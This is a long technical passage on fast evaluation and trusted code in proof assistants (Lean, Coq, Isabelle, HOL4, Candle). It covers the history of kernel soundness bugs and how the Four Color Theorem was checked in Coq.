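Lean's `bv_decide` tactic uses native evaluation in a more restricted way. It proves statements about *bitvectors*, fixed-length binary numbers like those in a processor, and uses an external SAT solver for the search.

Take the claim that, for one-bit numbers x and y, x AND y is never larger than x. In a counterexample, x AND y would be 1 and x would be 0. If z stands for x AND y, a counterexample has to satisfy all of these clauses:

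1. not z, or x
2. not z, or y
3. z, or not x, or not y
4. z
5. not x

Clauses 1 to 3 define z, and clauses 4 and 5 describe the counterexample. The tactic passes the clauses to the solver, which reports that no assignment satisfies them all and supplies a certificate. The certificate is in LRAT, a format in which each step lists the earlier clauses that justify it. Here one step is enough, and it lists clauses 4, 1 and 5, which the checker uses in that order. Clause 4 makes z true, so clause 1 makes x true, which contradicts clause 5. The checker does not have to search, because the certificate gives the order of the clauses. For 64-bit numbers the formula and the certificate are much longer, but the checker handles each step in the same way.

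The LRAT checker is a Lean function with a soundness theorem, and the translation from bitvectors to clauses also has a correctness proof in Lean. Lean could evaluate the checker in the kernel, but `bv_decide` compiles it, runs it on the formula and the certificate, and records the result as an axiom. As with other certificates, the solver is not part of the trusted code.

The user still has to trust Lean's compiler and the replacements in its standard library. According to the Lean manual, this is acceptable because the trusted code is larger but fixed and vetted. With `native_decide`, by contrast, a proof can bring in a faulty replacement from any library.

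Another option is to turn every step of the certificate into a proof step for the kernel, as the `lrat_proof` command in Lean's mathematical library does. This requires no trust in the compiler, but the proof term grows with the certificate, and Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, reports that it eventually runs out of memory. Szeider's tool uses the same compiled checker as `bv_decide`. On a 276 MB certificate, it needed about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa, the fastest verified checker in his comparison. Compiled Lean code can thus be much slower than the fastest available checker, but lrat_isa returns only a verdict, while Szeider's tool produces a Lean theorem.

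### Evaluation in the HOL family

HOL provers normally have to calculate by kernel inference. Abrahamsson and his co-authors give the example of summing a list, where the prover has to derive theorems such as sum [5; 9; 1] = 15.

Calculating by inference can be extremely slow. *Dandelion* (2022) describes a checker for approximations of elementary functions, written in the HOL4 prover. The checker computes with exact fractions, which grew so large that a single multiplication took up to six hours. *Dandelion* therefore uses CakeML, a verified compiler, to turn the slow part into a program that runs outside the prover. The compiled code has the same correctness guarantee as the HOL4 functions, but its input passes through an unverified parser.

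Isabelle lets users evaluate the same definitions by inference or by running compiled code. Its simplifier can use the equations that define a function as rewrite rules and derive the result by inference, which adds no trusted code. Its code generator turns these equations into a Standard ML program, which is compiled and run. Isabelle then accepts the result through an oracle, without deriving it. The user has to trust the code generator, the ML compiler and any instructions that replace an Isabelle type or function with an ML one. As in Lean, a wrong replacement can produce a false theorem.

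In 2008, Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow described a compiled evaluator for Isabelle that can also handle unknowns. It wraps every value in a label showing whether it is a function or an unfinished computation. Boespflug and colleagues tried such labels in an early version of their evaluator for Coq, and removing them made it 1.5 times faster on one test and 2.5 times faster on another.

### A small compute primitive for HOL4 and Candle

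Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) sped up evaluation in the Candle theorem prover with much less additional code. In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, they describe adding a single function to the kernel that interprets programs in a very simple language. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle stays as close as possible to HOL Light for its users, and its developers verified it in HOL4.

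Every value in this language is either a natural number or a pair of two values. HOL Theorem Prover's *HOL trindemossen-1*, the release notes for the HOL4 version that adopted the idea, give the data type as

`cv = Pair cv cv | Num num`

A list such as [5; 9; 1] can become a chain of pairs, with 5 in the first pair, 9 in the next, 1 in the last, and a 0 to mark the end. A tool outside the kernel translates the user's function into an equivalent one on numbers and pairs, and proves by ordinary inference that the two agree. The kernel function then takes the equations of the translated function and the expression to evaluate. It converts them into a compact internal form, runs the interpreter, turns the result back into a term and returns a theorem that the expression equals the result. Code outside the kernel then uses the proof of agreement to derive the theorem sum [5; 9; 1] = 15.

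The kernel function can be small because it handles few kinds of value. A program in this language cannot return a function, and the interpreter never has to compute with an unknown, so it needs no accumulators or procedure for comparing functions, and readback only has to write out numbers and pairs. Translating the user's definitions is more complicated, but the translation tool stays outside the trusted code because the kernel checks every step of its proofs. If the tool has a bug, the proof of agreement fails.

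Abrahamsson and Myreen extended Candle's soundness proof to cover its interpreter, showing that the interpreter's results agree with the logic's inference rules. In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, they explain that they copied the verified implementation for HOL4 with minor changes. The proof is about Candle's code, so HOL4 users have to trust that the copy behaves the same way.

In Candle, Abrahamsson and Myreen measured speedups of several orders of magnitude on some evaluation proofs. In HOL4, running the back end of the CakeML compiler inside the logic became about ten times faster. These speedups are relative to evaluation by inference, which is slower than Coq's step-by-step evaluator, so they can't be compared directly with the speedups from `vm_compute`.

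| Evaluator | Speed | Added trusted code |
|---|---|---|
| Coq, step by step | baseline for Coq | none |
| Coq, `vm_compute` | 33 to 45 times the baseline on Four Color graphs (1 GHz Pentium III) | bytecode compiler, comparison, readback, C interpreter |
| Coq, `native_compute` | mostly 2 to 5 times `vm_compute` (64-bit machine, 4 GB); about 4 times on Busy Beaver | translation to OCaml, OCaml compiler in a new role |
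| Lean, `decide` | speed of Lean's own reduction, with two evaluations | none |
| Lean, `decide +kernel` | speed of the kernel, with one evaluation | none |
| Lean, `native_decide` | speed of compiled Lean code | Lean's compiler and runtime, replacements in every library used |
| Lean, `bv_decide` | compiled checker; in Szeider's tool, about 15 times the processor time of lrat_isa (276 MB certificate) | Lean's compiler and runtime, replacements in the standard library |
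| Isabelle, simplifier | speed of inference | none |
| Isabelle, code generator | speed of compiled ML code | code generator, ML compiler, user-supplied replacements |
| Candle, compute primitive | up to several orders of magnitude faster than inference | one interpreter, covered by Candle's soundness proof |
| HOL4, compute primitive | about 10 times faster than before on the CakeML back end | a copy of Candle's interpreter |

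## What do machine arithmetic and arrays inside the kernel gain, and what has gone wrong?

Even a compiled program multiplies slowly if its numbers are numerals of the logic, because it has to work through them digit by digit. A kernel needs a *primitive* to use the processor's own multiplication. A primitive is an operation that the kernel performs by running fast external code instead of evaluating the operation's logical definition. Lean has primitives for natural numbers, and Coq has them for integers, arrays and floating-point numbers. These primitives have caused *soundness bugs* in both systems, which are faults that let a kernel accept a false theorem.

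### Lean's natural numbers

Lean's definitions of the natural numbers and of multiplication are unary, like Barendregt's four equations. To avoid computing with long strings of successor symbols, the kernel stores numbers in binary, as *literals*, and has an extra reduction rule:

if a and b are literals, replace a × b with the literal that GMP returns for their product.

GMP is a widely used C and assembly library for arithmetic on whole numbers of any size. The kernel's rule for arithmetic with GMP works only when both numbers are known. For an expression with a variable, such as x × 3, the kernel uses the definition of multiplication instead, so it also needs a rule for treating the literal 3 as the successor of 2.

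Lean's kernel assumes without proof that GMP always gives the same product as the definition of multiplication. A proof would need a mathematical model of the C and assembly code involved, so an ordinary theorem about natural numbers could not establish this.

Schoolbook multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes about n² steps. A library that works on 64 bits at a time needs about (n/64)² steps, 4,096 times fewer, and each step runs a few machine instructions instead of applying a logical rule. For very large numbers, the GMP library switches to methods that need even fewer steps.

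The fast rule applies only to Lean's built-in type of natural numbers. In *Trusting native_decide*, a thread on Lean's chat server (Voss, GasStationManager and colleagues, 2025), Jason Rute asked what would happen if he made his own copy of the type with the same definition. Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent Lean checker called lean4lean, answered that it would be extremely slow, because the kernel would compute in unary.

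### Coq's machine integers

Coq's primitive integers are closer to the hardware. They have a fixed size of 63 bits, because OCaml keeps one bit of each 64-bit word for its own use. Coq gives their operations no logical definition, only reduction rules that replace 2 + 3, for example, with 5. A user can compute with these rules, but cannot prove from them that x + y = y + x. Coq's library therefore adds axioms that connect machine integers with ordinary ones. The axiom for addition is

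value(x + y) = (value(x) + value(y)) mod 2⁶³

where value(x) is the ordinary integer that x stands for. The axiom takes a remainder because a sum too large for 63 bits wraps around to a smaller number. Anyone who needs larger numbers has to build them from several machine integers and prove from the axioms that the carries are right.

The reader has to trust these axioms as well as the code. If the axioms and the code disagreed anywhere, every statement would become provable, as can happen with a faulty replacement under `native_decide`.

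Armand, Grégoire and colleagues (2010) described an earlier design for machine integers and arrays in *Extending Coq with Imperative Features and its Application to SAT Verification*. They wanted Coq to check SAT solver traces by reflection, and they state that their two extensions preserve the correctness of Coq's evaluation. A checker for such traces constantly looks up earlier clauses by number. If four million clauses are stored in a balanced tree, each lookup takes about 22 steps, compared with one in an array.

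### Persistent arrays

A processor changes an array by overwriting an entry, but a function in the logic cannot overwrite anything. Suppose b is the array a with entry 3 changed from 5 to 9. Entry 3 of a must still be 5, because a theorem may mention both arrays. Copying the whole array for every change would be safe, but each change to an array of a million entries would take a million steps.

A *persistent array* overwrites the entry anyway and keeps a record of the old value. It stores only the latest version, b, in full. The older version, a, becomes a short record that it matches b except at entry 3, where its value is 5. A program that uses only the latest version runs almost as fast as with an ordinary array.

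The arrays never change in the logic, but the kernel overwrites them in memory and has to undo the changes whenever it needs an older version. In versions 8.13 to 8.16.0, Coq's kernel did not always do this when it compared two arrays, so it could compare the overwritten contents instead of the old ones.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits and an exponent, and the processor rounds every result to fit. In 2019, Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux worked on making these numbers primitives of Coq. A proof can use them to bound a real number quickly, as long as it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Most processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, which specifies exactly what each basic operation returns, so axioms can describe these operations.

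A kernel needs its own equality for floating-point numbers, because the processor's comparison does not behave like equality in logic. The standard has two zeros, 0.0 and −0.0, which compare as equal, although 1/0.0 is +∞ and 1/(−0.0) is −∞. A kernel that accepted the two zeros as equal would also have to accept +∞ = −∞. The standard also has a value NaN, "not a number", for results such as 0/0. NaN does not compare as equal to itself, whereas in logic everything equals itself. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) describe an equality that compares bit patterns, so that NaN equals NaN and the two zeros differ.

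Lean uses the processor's floating-point operations more cautiously than Coq does. Since version 4.33.0, Lean has defined floats in its logic, and the kernel evaluates that definition. Only compiled code uses the processor's operations, so a mismatch between the processor and the definition can compromise only proofs that rely on native evaluation.

### Coq's list of critical bugs

Coq's *critical-bugs.md* is the developers' own record of serious bugs since version 8.0. The edition for Coq 8.20 contains 49 bugs that they have fixed and six that they have not. The table sorts them by the part of Coq at fault:

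| Part of Coq | Fixed | Open in 8.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive integers, arrays and floats | 12 | 1 |
| Bytecode machine and native compilation, in bugs without primitives | 9 | 2 |
| Core rules: typing, modules, universes, records and the plain evaluator | 22 | 1 |
| Elsewhere: library axioms, warnings about unsafe options, side effects, proof files | 6 | 2 |

The fast evaluators and the primitives account for 21 of the 49 fixed bugs, almost as many as the core rules do. Eleven of the 12 fixed bugs in primitives arose during the development of versions 8.10 to 8.13, when the developers added the current integers, then floats, then arrays. One of those 11 never reached a release.

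The developers fixed some of these bugs quickly. Floating-point operations could overflow a buffer in the bytecode machine in version 8.13.0, and this was fixed in 8.13.1. But the machine also got one integer operation wrong for large shifts for about five years, from version 8.10 to 8.19. Another of its bugs, which let tactics alter stored values that the machine relied on, lasted from version 8.1 in 2007 until version 8.17.0 in 2023. Bugs in the core rules could also survive for more than a decade. A gap in the checks on *universes*, the levels that stop a type from containing itself, lasted from May 2006 to August 2019.

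Coq also comes with a separate checker, coqchk, which has no bytecode machine or native compilation. According to the list, 17 of the 21 bugs in the fast evaluators and primitives did not affect coqchk. Rechecking a proof with it therefore removes much of the extra risk but loses the fast evaluators' speed.

### How fast code and definitions come apart

The simplest case is overflow, where some input needs more than the fixed amount of space the fast code sets aside. Coq's bytecode machine could confuse two constructors of a data type that had more than 256 of them, the number of values that fit in one byte. The logic doesn't limit the number of constructors, so a proof about the definition doesn't reveal the problem. Overflow can also damage memory. According to the list, three bugs from version 8.13, in primitive floats, primitive arrays or both, allowed arbitrary code execution, so a crafted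 proof could take control of the process checking it.

Fast code can also give wrong results on only a few inputs. Coq versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 got some long multiplications wrong on 32-bit machines. The product 2³² × 2³¹ is 2⁶³, which is one too large for a single 63-bit integer, so Coq returns a high part and a low part, which should be 1 and 0. A forum user who reproduced the bug in *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine* got 2 and 0. The developers rated the bug critical because it made large-number arithmetic incorrect on those machines.

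The same post shows how hard it is to classify bugs. Coq's documentation had attributed the bug to the bytecode machine alone, but the user got the wrong product from the ordinary evaluator too. The documentation now lists all three evaluators as affected. It still lists coqchk as unaffected because coqchk has no bytecode machine, which is a weak reason if the ordinary evaluator was also wrong.

Sometimes the code works as intended, but its logical description is wrong. Coq 8.11 had an incorrect axiom for the ≤ comparison of floats that let users prove a false statement. Testing the comparison code would not have revealed the mistake, because the code was correct.

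Lean had a mismatch of this sort outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof based on a function that extracts part of a string, whose compiled code did not match its logical model. The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security firm came across it while testing a code-review method with the AI model GPT-5.6.

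### Lean's kernel bugs in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Carneiro wrote in *Trusting native_decide* that Lean's list of kernel primitives had been "steadily expanding" and that this had introduced two soundness bugs, which he did not identify there. His remark is consistent with Coq's record, where most of the bugs in primitives arrived with new primitives.

Most of the bugs discovered in the summer of 2026 were of a different kind. Lean (2026) issued version 4.32.1 on 22 July to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such programs already had simpler ways to get bad proofs accepted.

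A more serious case came six days later, when Ramana Kumar produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a process that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Both Lean and the independent checker nanoda accepted it, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* traces the error to the kernel skipping a type check on some parameters of recursive data types. The developers had a fix one hour after the report. The security company VulnCheck, in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every Lean 4 version before 4.32.2 as affected.

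Nanoda did not have this bug. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated nanoda bug. A second checker therefore protects less well against deliberate attacks than against accidents, because an accidental error is unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs, but an attacker can look for a proof that does.

Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) report three further ways to prove a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models. One was in a shortcut in the kernel's test for definitional equality. The test can miss true equalities, so it may accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so it would accept a = c if it had already accepted the other two. The result then depended on the order of the checks, and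 a crafted input could use this to produce a contradiction. The developers replaced the groups with a plain record of the pairs the kernel had compared.

Another of the three bugs was an overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the support code that manages memory for every Lean program. A 32-bit counter counted the references to each object, and a proof could make it wrap around. The remaining bug was in a core rule, the test for whether an expression is a proposition.

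The notes for Lean versions 4.33.0 and 4.34.0 describe eight soundness bugs, counting the two from July. Six were in the logic's rules or the module system, one was in the equality shortcut and one was in the runtime. None was in the kernel's own code for arithmetic. But version 4.34.0 also requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in earlier GMP versions can make Lean's results unsound in corner cases. GMP is the kind of widely tested, off-the-shelf product that Gonthier was willing to rely on.

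### Are primitives more dangerous than other kernel code?

The Coq list cannot settle this because it gives bug counts but not the amount of code involved or how much that code is used. Fast evaluators and primitives account for 43% of the fixed bugs. If they make up much less than 43% of the kernel, they are unusually risky, though they may also have received unusual attention. Guillaume Melquiond found or helped find seven of the 21 bugs, so the count might have been a third lower without his work.

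The Lean bugs of 2026 are stronger evidence that the number of known bugs depends on how hard people look. Older versions had shorter bug lists but were no safer. The bug behind the Collatz proof, a missing check, had existed since the start of Lean 4. It came to light in a summer when people were using AI systems to search the kernel, and several other old bugs turned up within two months.

A soundness bug also matters less to someone proving a theorem in good faith than to someone checking a stranger's proof. According to the 4.34.0 notes, the three bugs that Selsam reported need a deliberately constructed input. Most of Coq's bugs in primitives affect only proofs that use those primitives, or the bytecode or native evaluators, and the list links none of its entries to a published theorem that turned out to be false. But an honest proof with a large calculation is the most likely to use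 fast arithmetic, and the 32-bit multiplication bug could have spoiled such a proof by accident by giving a wrong product.

### Defences

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, calls soundness bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent" and recommends independent checkers as a safeguard. When two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) listed the independent kernels nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn, and introduced the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that hosts such kernels.

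Independent programmers can still make the same mistake. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof based on the faulty test for propositions, although it rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the equality shortcut. The runtime overflow did not affect kernels that run without Lean's runtime. Similarly, a second kernel protects against a GMP bug only if it uses different arithmetic code.

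Testing takes less work than building a second kernel. Lean's developers compared their floating-point model with the processor's results on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite. No suite can cover every case, since an operation on two 64-bit floats has 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible inputs. Test writers therefore concentrate on edge cases where they expect mistakes, such as zeros, infinities and results halfway between two floats.

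A kernel can also reject risky inputs. Since version 4.34.0, Lean's kernel has by default limited each number it computes to 128 MB, which is enough for more than 300 million decimal digits. Previously, a proof a few lines long could make the kernel compute a number many gigabytes in size.

A proof that a primitive agrees with its definition would cover all inputs, to the extent that the model of the code is accurate. Candle's compute function has such a proof, but GMP inside Lean and the processor arithmetic inside Coq do not. Rute suggested an easier route for Lean, which is to prove improvements to the kernel correct in lean4lean before adopting them. Carneiro says the kernel's algorithms are "not really optimized at all", so improving them may speed up checking without any new primitives.

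## How was the Four Color Theorem checked inside Coq?

The Four Color Theorem is the result that four colors are enough to color any map in the plane so that neighboring regions get different colors. Each region has to be in one piece, and regions that meet only at a corner do not count as neighbors. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. People doubted their proof because it combined assembly-language programs with a manual analysis of about 10,000 cases, in which readers found several small errors.

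Robertson, Sanders and colleagues tried to read the original proof, gave up, and gave a simpler one along the same lines in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994). Gonthier formalized this version. He recalls in *Formal Proof* (2008) that he began in 2000 by proving part of its code correct, to see how far proof assistants had come. Because a correctness proof is of little use if the specification is wrong, he went on to formalize the whole theorem and finished in 2005.

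### Reducible and unavoidable configurations

We only need to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. We can turn any other map into one of these by covering its corners with small extra regions, which we delete after coloring. Suppose some of these maps need five colors, and take one with the fewest regions, called a *minimal counterexample*.

Euler's formula for a map with N corners, E borders and F regions is N − E + F = 2. Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so 3N = 2E, and therefore

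2E = 6F − 12.

Since 2E is also the total number of sides of all the regions, the average region has slightly fewer than six sides, and at least one region must have five or fewer.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe tried to show that a minimal counterexample cannot contain a region with five or fewer sides. If we erase one or two of the region's borders, the smaller map has a four-coloring. When the region has at most four sides, we can choose the borders so that this coloring leaves a color free for it. For a pentagon, Kempe tried to free a color by swapping colors in two parts of the map. P. J. Heawood showed in 1890 that making both swaps does not always work, as Wilson explains in his history of the problem.

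The proof by Robertson and colleagues uses larger groups of regions. A *configuration* is a group of regions together with the ring of regions around it, and it is *reducible* if it cannot occur in a minimal counterexample. They list 633 configurations and show that each one is reducible and that every minimal counterexample contains at least one of them, so no minimal counterexample exists.

### Ring colorings and Kempe chains

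Coloring borders instead of regions, an idea P. G. Tait published in 1880, helps in testing whether a configuration is reducible. The region colors are numbered 0 to 3 in binary, and each border is labeled with the bitwise sum of the colors on its two sides. Neighboring regions have different colors, so every label is 1, 2 or 3, and the three borders at each corner have three different labels. Conversely, any labeling with this property gives a four-coloring of the regions.

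We cut the map around the configuration, through the borders between neighboring ring regions, so a ring of 14 regions gives 14 cut borders. The colors of these borders, listed in order, form a *ring coloring*. We can color the whole map if the parts inside and outside the cut have colorings that agree on the cut borders.

If they disagree, we may be able to change the outer coloring. If we ignore the borders with color 1, every corner outside the cut has one border of color 2 and one of color 3, so these borders form paths, called *Kempe chains*. A chain that starts at one cut border ends at another. Swapping 2 and 3 along a chain gives another valid coloring. Two chains cannot cross, because they have no corner in common.

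The program does not know what the outer part looks like, so it has to allow for every possible arrangement of chains. It works as follows:

1. Start with the set of ring colorings that extend to the inside of the configuration.
2. Add a ring coloring if, for every arrangement of chains it could have, some choice of swaps turns it into a coloring already in the set.
3. Add every coloring that results from permuting the three colors of one in the set.
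4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.

If the final set contains every possible ring coloring, the configuration is reducible, because a smaller map gives a coloring of the outer part and a series of swaps makes that coloring fit the inside.

### A square and a pentagon by hand

The simplest interesting case is a single square region with four regions around it. The colors of the four cut borders must have a bitwise sum of 0, so each color appears an even number of times. This leaves 21 ring colorings, three with all four borders the same color and 18 with two borders of one color and two of another.

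Fifteen of the 21 ring colorings extend to the inside. A coloring extends when all four cut borders have the same color, or when the two borders of each color are next to each other. For example, if the sides of the square have colors 2, 3, 2, 3, all four cut borders have color 1. If the sides have colors 1, 2, 1, 3, the cut borders have colors 3, 3, 2, 2.

The other six colorings alternate, like 2, 3, 2, 3. Since no cut border here has color 1, all four are ends of chains. The chains cannot cross, so there are only two possible arrangements:

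- If one chain joins the first and second borders and another joins the third and fourth, swap the colors on the first chain. The result is 3, 2, 2, 3, which extends.
- If one chain joins the second and third borders and another joins the first and fourth, swap the colors on the chain between the second and third. The result is 2, 2, 3, 3, which also extends.

So we can add 2, 3, 2, 3 to the set, and permuting the colors adds the other five. The square is reducible.

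The same procedure fails for a pentagon. Of the 60 ring colorings, 30 extend to the inside, and these are the ones with three equal colors in a row. The coloring 2, 1, 2, 2, 3 does not extend. Suppose that, ignoring color 1, chains join the first border to the third and the fourth to the fifth. The available swaps then give 3, 1, 3, 2, 3; 2, 1, 2, 3, 2; and 3, 1, 3, 3, 2, none of which extends. Ignoring color 2 or color 3 instead doesn't help, because each choice also allows an arrangement in which every swap fails. By symmetry, the other 29 colorings that don't extend fail in the same way, so the procedure stops without adding any.

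### Reducibility checks with 20 million cases

Of the 633 configurations, 137 have rings of 14 regions, the largest size. According to Gonthier, each of them has about 300,000 ring colorings, a million chain arrangements and 20 million compatible pairs of a coloring and an arrangement. The C program by Robertson and colleagues relied on arrays and tricks with machine integers. Coq's language had neither at the time, so Gonthier needed different data structures.

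Gonthier stores each set of ring colorings as a tree that branches at each level by the color of the next border. Each path from the root to a leaf represents one coloring, and identical subtrees can share memory. A similar tree stores the chain arrangements as strings. A dash marks a border of color 1, an opening bracket marks the start of a chain, and one of two closing brackets marks its end, depending on whether the two ends have equal or different colors. Because chains do not cross, each closing bracket matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

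The trees hold the colorings and arrangements that the program has yet to process. These sets are large at first, but so regular that they take little memory, and they shrink quickly. Each leaf of the coloring tree also stores a count of the remaining arrangements compatible with that coloring. For 2, 3, 2, 3 in the square, this count starts at two and falls to zero once the program removes both arrangements. The program can then move the coloring to the solved set without searching through the arrangements again. It visits each of the 20 million pairs at most twice.

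This program, `check_reducible`, is the checking function of a reflective proof. Once Gonthier has proved it sound, he can prove that a configuration with a ring of 14 is reducible in two logical steps. A proof written out in full would have more than 20 million cases. Coq 7.3.1 took an hour to check one of these two-step proofs.

For configurations whose final set does not contain every ring coloring, Robertson and colleagues specify a *contract*, a set of one to four borders to erase. Erasing them produces a map smaller than the minimal counterexample, so this map has a four-coloring, and the program only has to show that the final set contains every ring coloring the map can produce. A separate argument must show that erasing the borders never leaves a region on both sides of the same border.

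Robertson and colleagues expected that a list of configurations without contracts existed, but did not look for one. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, found one with 2,822 configurations, more than four times as many as theirs. The longer list makes the argument simpler but requires many more checks.

### Searching the neighborhoods

To prove that every minimal counterexample contains one of the 633 configurations, Robertson and colleagues use a method called *discharging*. They give each region with k sides a charge of 10(6 − k), so that a pentagon has 10, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −10. By the equation 2E = 6F − 12, the total charge is

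10(6F − 2E) = 120.

Then 32 rules move charge between neighboring regions. The first rule, for example, moves 2 units from each pentagon to each of its five neighbors. The total stays at 120, so at least one region ends up with a positive charge. The proof shows that one of the configurations, not counting its ring, always lies within two layers of such a region.

If the central region has many sides, this takes only a short calculation. As long as no listed configuration is present, each neighbor contributes at most 5 units. A region with d sides therefore ends with a charge of at most

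10(6 − d) + 5d = 60 − 5d,

which is not positive when d is 12 or more. Robertson and colleagues also handled central regions with five or six sides by hand. For 7 to 11 sides, they wrote about 13,000 lines of case analysis for a computer to check.

The search keeps a record, called a *part*, of the possible numbers of sides for each region near the center. At first the part fixes only the center. The script then picks a nearby region and splits the problem in two: either it has at most c sides, or it has at least c + 1. Each branch continues until one of three arguments settles it:

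- The part is a special case of one already settled, possibly after a rotation or reflection.
- Every neighborhood that fits the part contains a listed configuration.
- The center cannot end up with a positive charge.

For the argument about charge, the script lists pairs of neighbors of the center so that each neighbor appears exactly twice. The program bounds the charge that each pair can contribute, adds up the bounds and divides by two. Bounding neighbors in pairs can give a tighter bound than bounding them separately, because the numbers of sides needed for one neighbor to contribute charge may rule out charge from the other.

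Gonthier wrote tactics that read the case-splitting instructions as a Coq proof script, and used reflective programs for the automatic checks at the ends of the branches. He had to write new scripts for centers with five or six sides because the original arguments relied on pictures. The script for six sides is 640 lines long.

Gonthier had to debug most of these reflective programs even after he had proved them sound. They contained off-by-one errors, misspelled constants and mistakes in the discharging rules, so they returned false on cases they should have accepted. Since Coq's language had no debugging tools, he found the errors by stepping through the proof script.

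Gonthier also found a simpler way to recognize a configuration in a neighborhood. The C program constructs a match between the regions of the two maps and then rechecks it. Gonthier's program only walks through both maps along the same tree of borders and compares the numbers of sides. He gave one general proof that a successful walk guarantees a copy of the whole configuration, including its ring. For this step, the paper by Robertson and colleagues relies on a "folklore" theorem and omits its proof as straightforward but lengthy.

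### Hypermaps

Mathematicians usually treat maps as drawings in the plane and rely on pictures to show what lies inside a ring. Coq cannot use pictures, and the *Jordan Curve Theorem*, which states that a closed curve separates an inside from an outside, is hard to prove formally. Gonthier therefore used *hypermaps*, which describe a map without a drawing.

A hypermap is a finite set of *darts* with three functions e, n and f, such that

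e(n(f(x))) = x for every dart x.

We can picture each dart as a point inside a region, next to one of the region's corners. The function f moves to the next dart around the region, n moves to the next dart around the corner, and e moves diagonally across a border. Each region is a cycle of f, each corner is a cycle of n, and each border is a cycle of e.

Let F, N and E be the numbers of these cycles, D the number of darts and C the number of connected pieces. Gonthier defines a hypermap as *planar* if

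E + N + F = D + 2C.

For example, a single border with a corner at each end has two darts. Both e and f swap them, and n leaves them fixed, so the equation is 1 + 2 + 1 = 2 + 2 and the hypermap is planar. If instead there are three darts and each function rotates all three, the left side is 3 and the right side is 5, so the hypermap is not planar.

A program can check whether a hypermap meets this definition by counting, and a proof can use the definition by removing one dart at a time. Gonthier also proved the definition equivalent to a version of the Jordan Curve Theorem for hypermaps. This equivalence supports the definition and lets the proof cut a map along a ring. Because e, n and f play symmetrical roles, he could reuse many theorems about one of them for the other two.

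The 633 configurations also need a form that a fast program can use. Gonthier wrote each one as a short sequence of building steps. The sequence H R³ Y Y, read from right to left, constructs the square and its ring. One function uses the steps to build a hypermap, another uses them to compute the ring colorings, and a third uses them to produce the tree for recognizing the configuration. He proved that the results correspond, so the soundness theorem for `check_reducible` applies to the hypermap even though the program never handles it. He had first tried lists of neighboring regions, as in the C programs, but these required much awkward index arithmetic. The new format also made the configuration data five times smaller.

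### Running times

On a Sun Sparc 20 workstation, the programs by Robertson and colleagues took about three hours to check reducibility and 20 minutes to check unavoidability. Ten years later, Coq 7.3.1 took three days to check Gonthier's proof, about 20 times as long, despite newer hardware and more sophisticated algorithms. Gonthier could use complicated algorithms because he proved them correct, whereas Robertson and colleagues had to keep theirs simple enough for people to review.

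Gonthier expected later versions of Coq to cut the time to a few hours. By 2008 his reducibility proofs called `vm_compute`, and Boespflug and colleagues later measured just over three hours to check the configurations on the bytecode machine. The larger trusted code therefore saved about three days for this theorem, but the proof did not depend on it.

### What readers still have to trust

The formal proof removes the need to trust any program written specially for the Four Color Theorem, and it also covers the mathematics that connects these programs to the theorem. Even small details of that connection had mattered. Robertson and colleagues, for example, worried that the drawings of the 633 configurations in their paper might not match the file their program read, so they added a check.

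Gonthier proved the theorem for maps in the ordinary plane, not just for hypermaps, to keep its statement short. He did this by approximating the maps' regions on a fine grid. By his 2008 count, a reader has to understand about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers, whereas stating the theorem for hypermaps would have required about 5,000 lines of combinatorics. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, he puts the share that Coq checks without human review at 99.8%.

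Readers still have to trust Coq and its evaluator, the OCaml compiler and the machine. Gonthier defends this by saying that they are widely tested. In his 2008 article he adds that a proof checker runs on many different inputs, whereas a program written for one theorem runs on the same input every time, so rerunning it does not reveal a programmer's mistake.

This argument is strongest for the original check, which ran in Coq 7.3.1 on the plain evaluator that every Coq proof relies on. Gonthier stressed that the language had no machine integers, floating-point numbers or arrays. Coq has since added all three, which introduced the bugs described earlier. The argument is weaker for `vm_compute`. Most proofs involve far less computation than this one, so wide use does not show that a fast evaluator correctly handles trees with hundreds of thousands of leaves.

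But there is other evidence for the computations. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the paper's referees, rewrote both of the original programs in Pascal and ran them on two different processors, with no discrepancies. A bug in Coq's evaluator would mislead us about a configuration only if it returned true for one that is not reducible and the C and Pascal programs made the same mistake. Agreement between these programs is not evidence for the reasoning that connects their results to the theorem, but Coq's kernel checked that reasoning too, and most of it needs little computation.

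Gonthier's original scripts worked only in Coq 7.3.1, but readers can repeat the check with *The Four Color Theorem*, the maintained version of the proof. It is available as a Coq package, and the build can use several processor cores at once. An independent checker could also verify the stored proof term, but it would have to repeat all the reducibility computations. With an evaluator as slow as the one in Coq 7.3.1, this would take days, which is still practical for a theorem of this importance.

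## When is a certificate cheaper to check than the answer is to compute?

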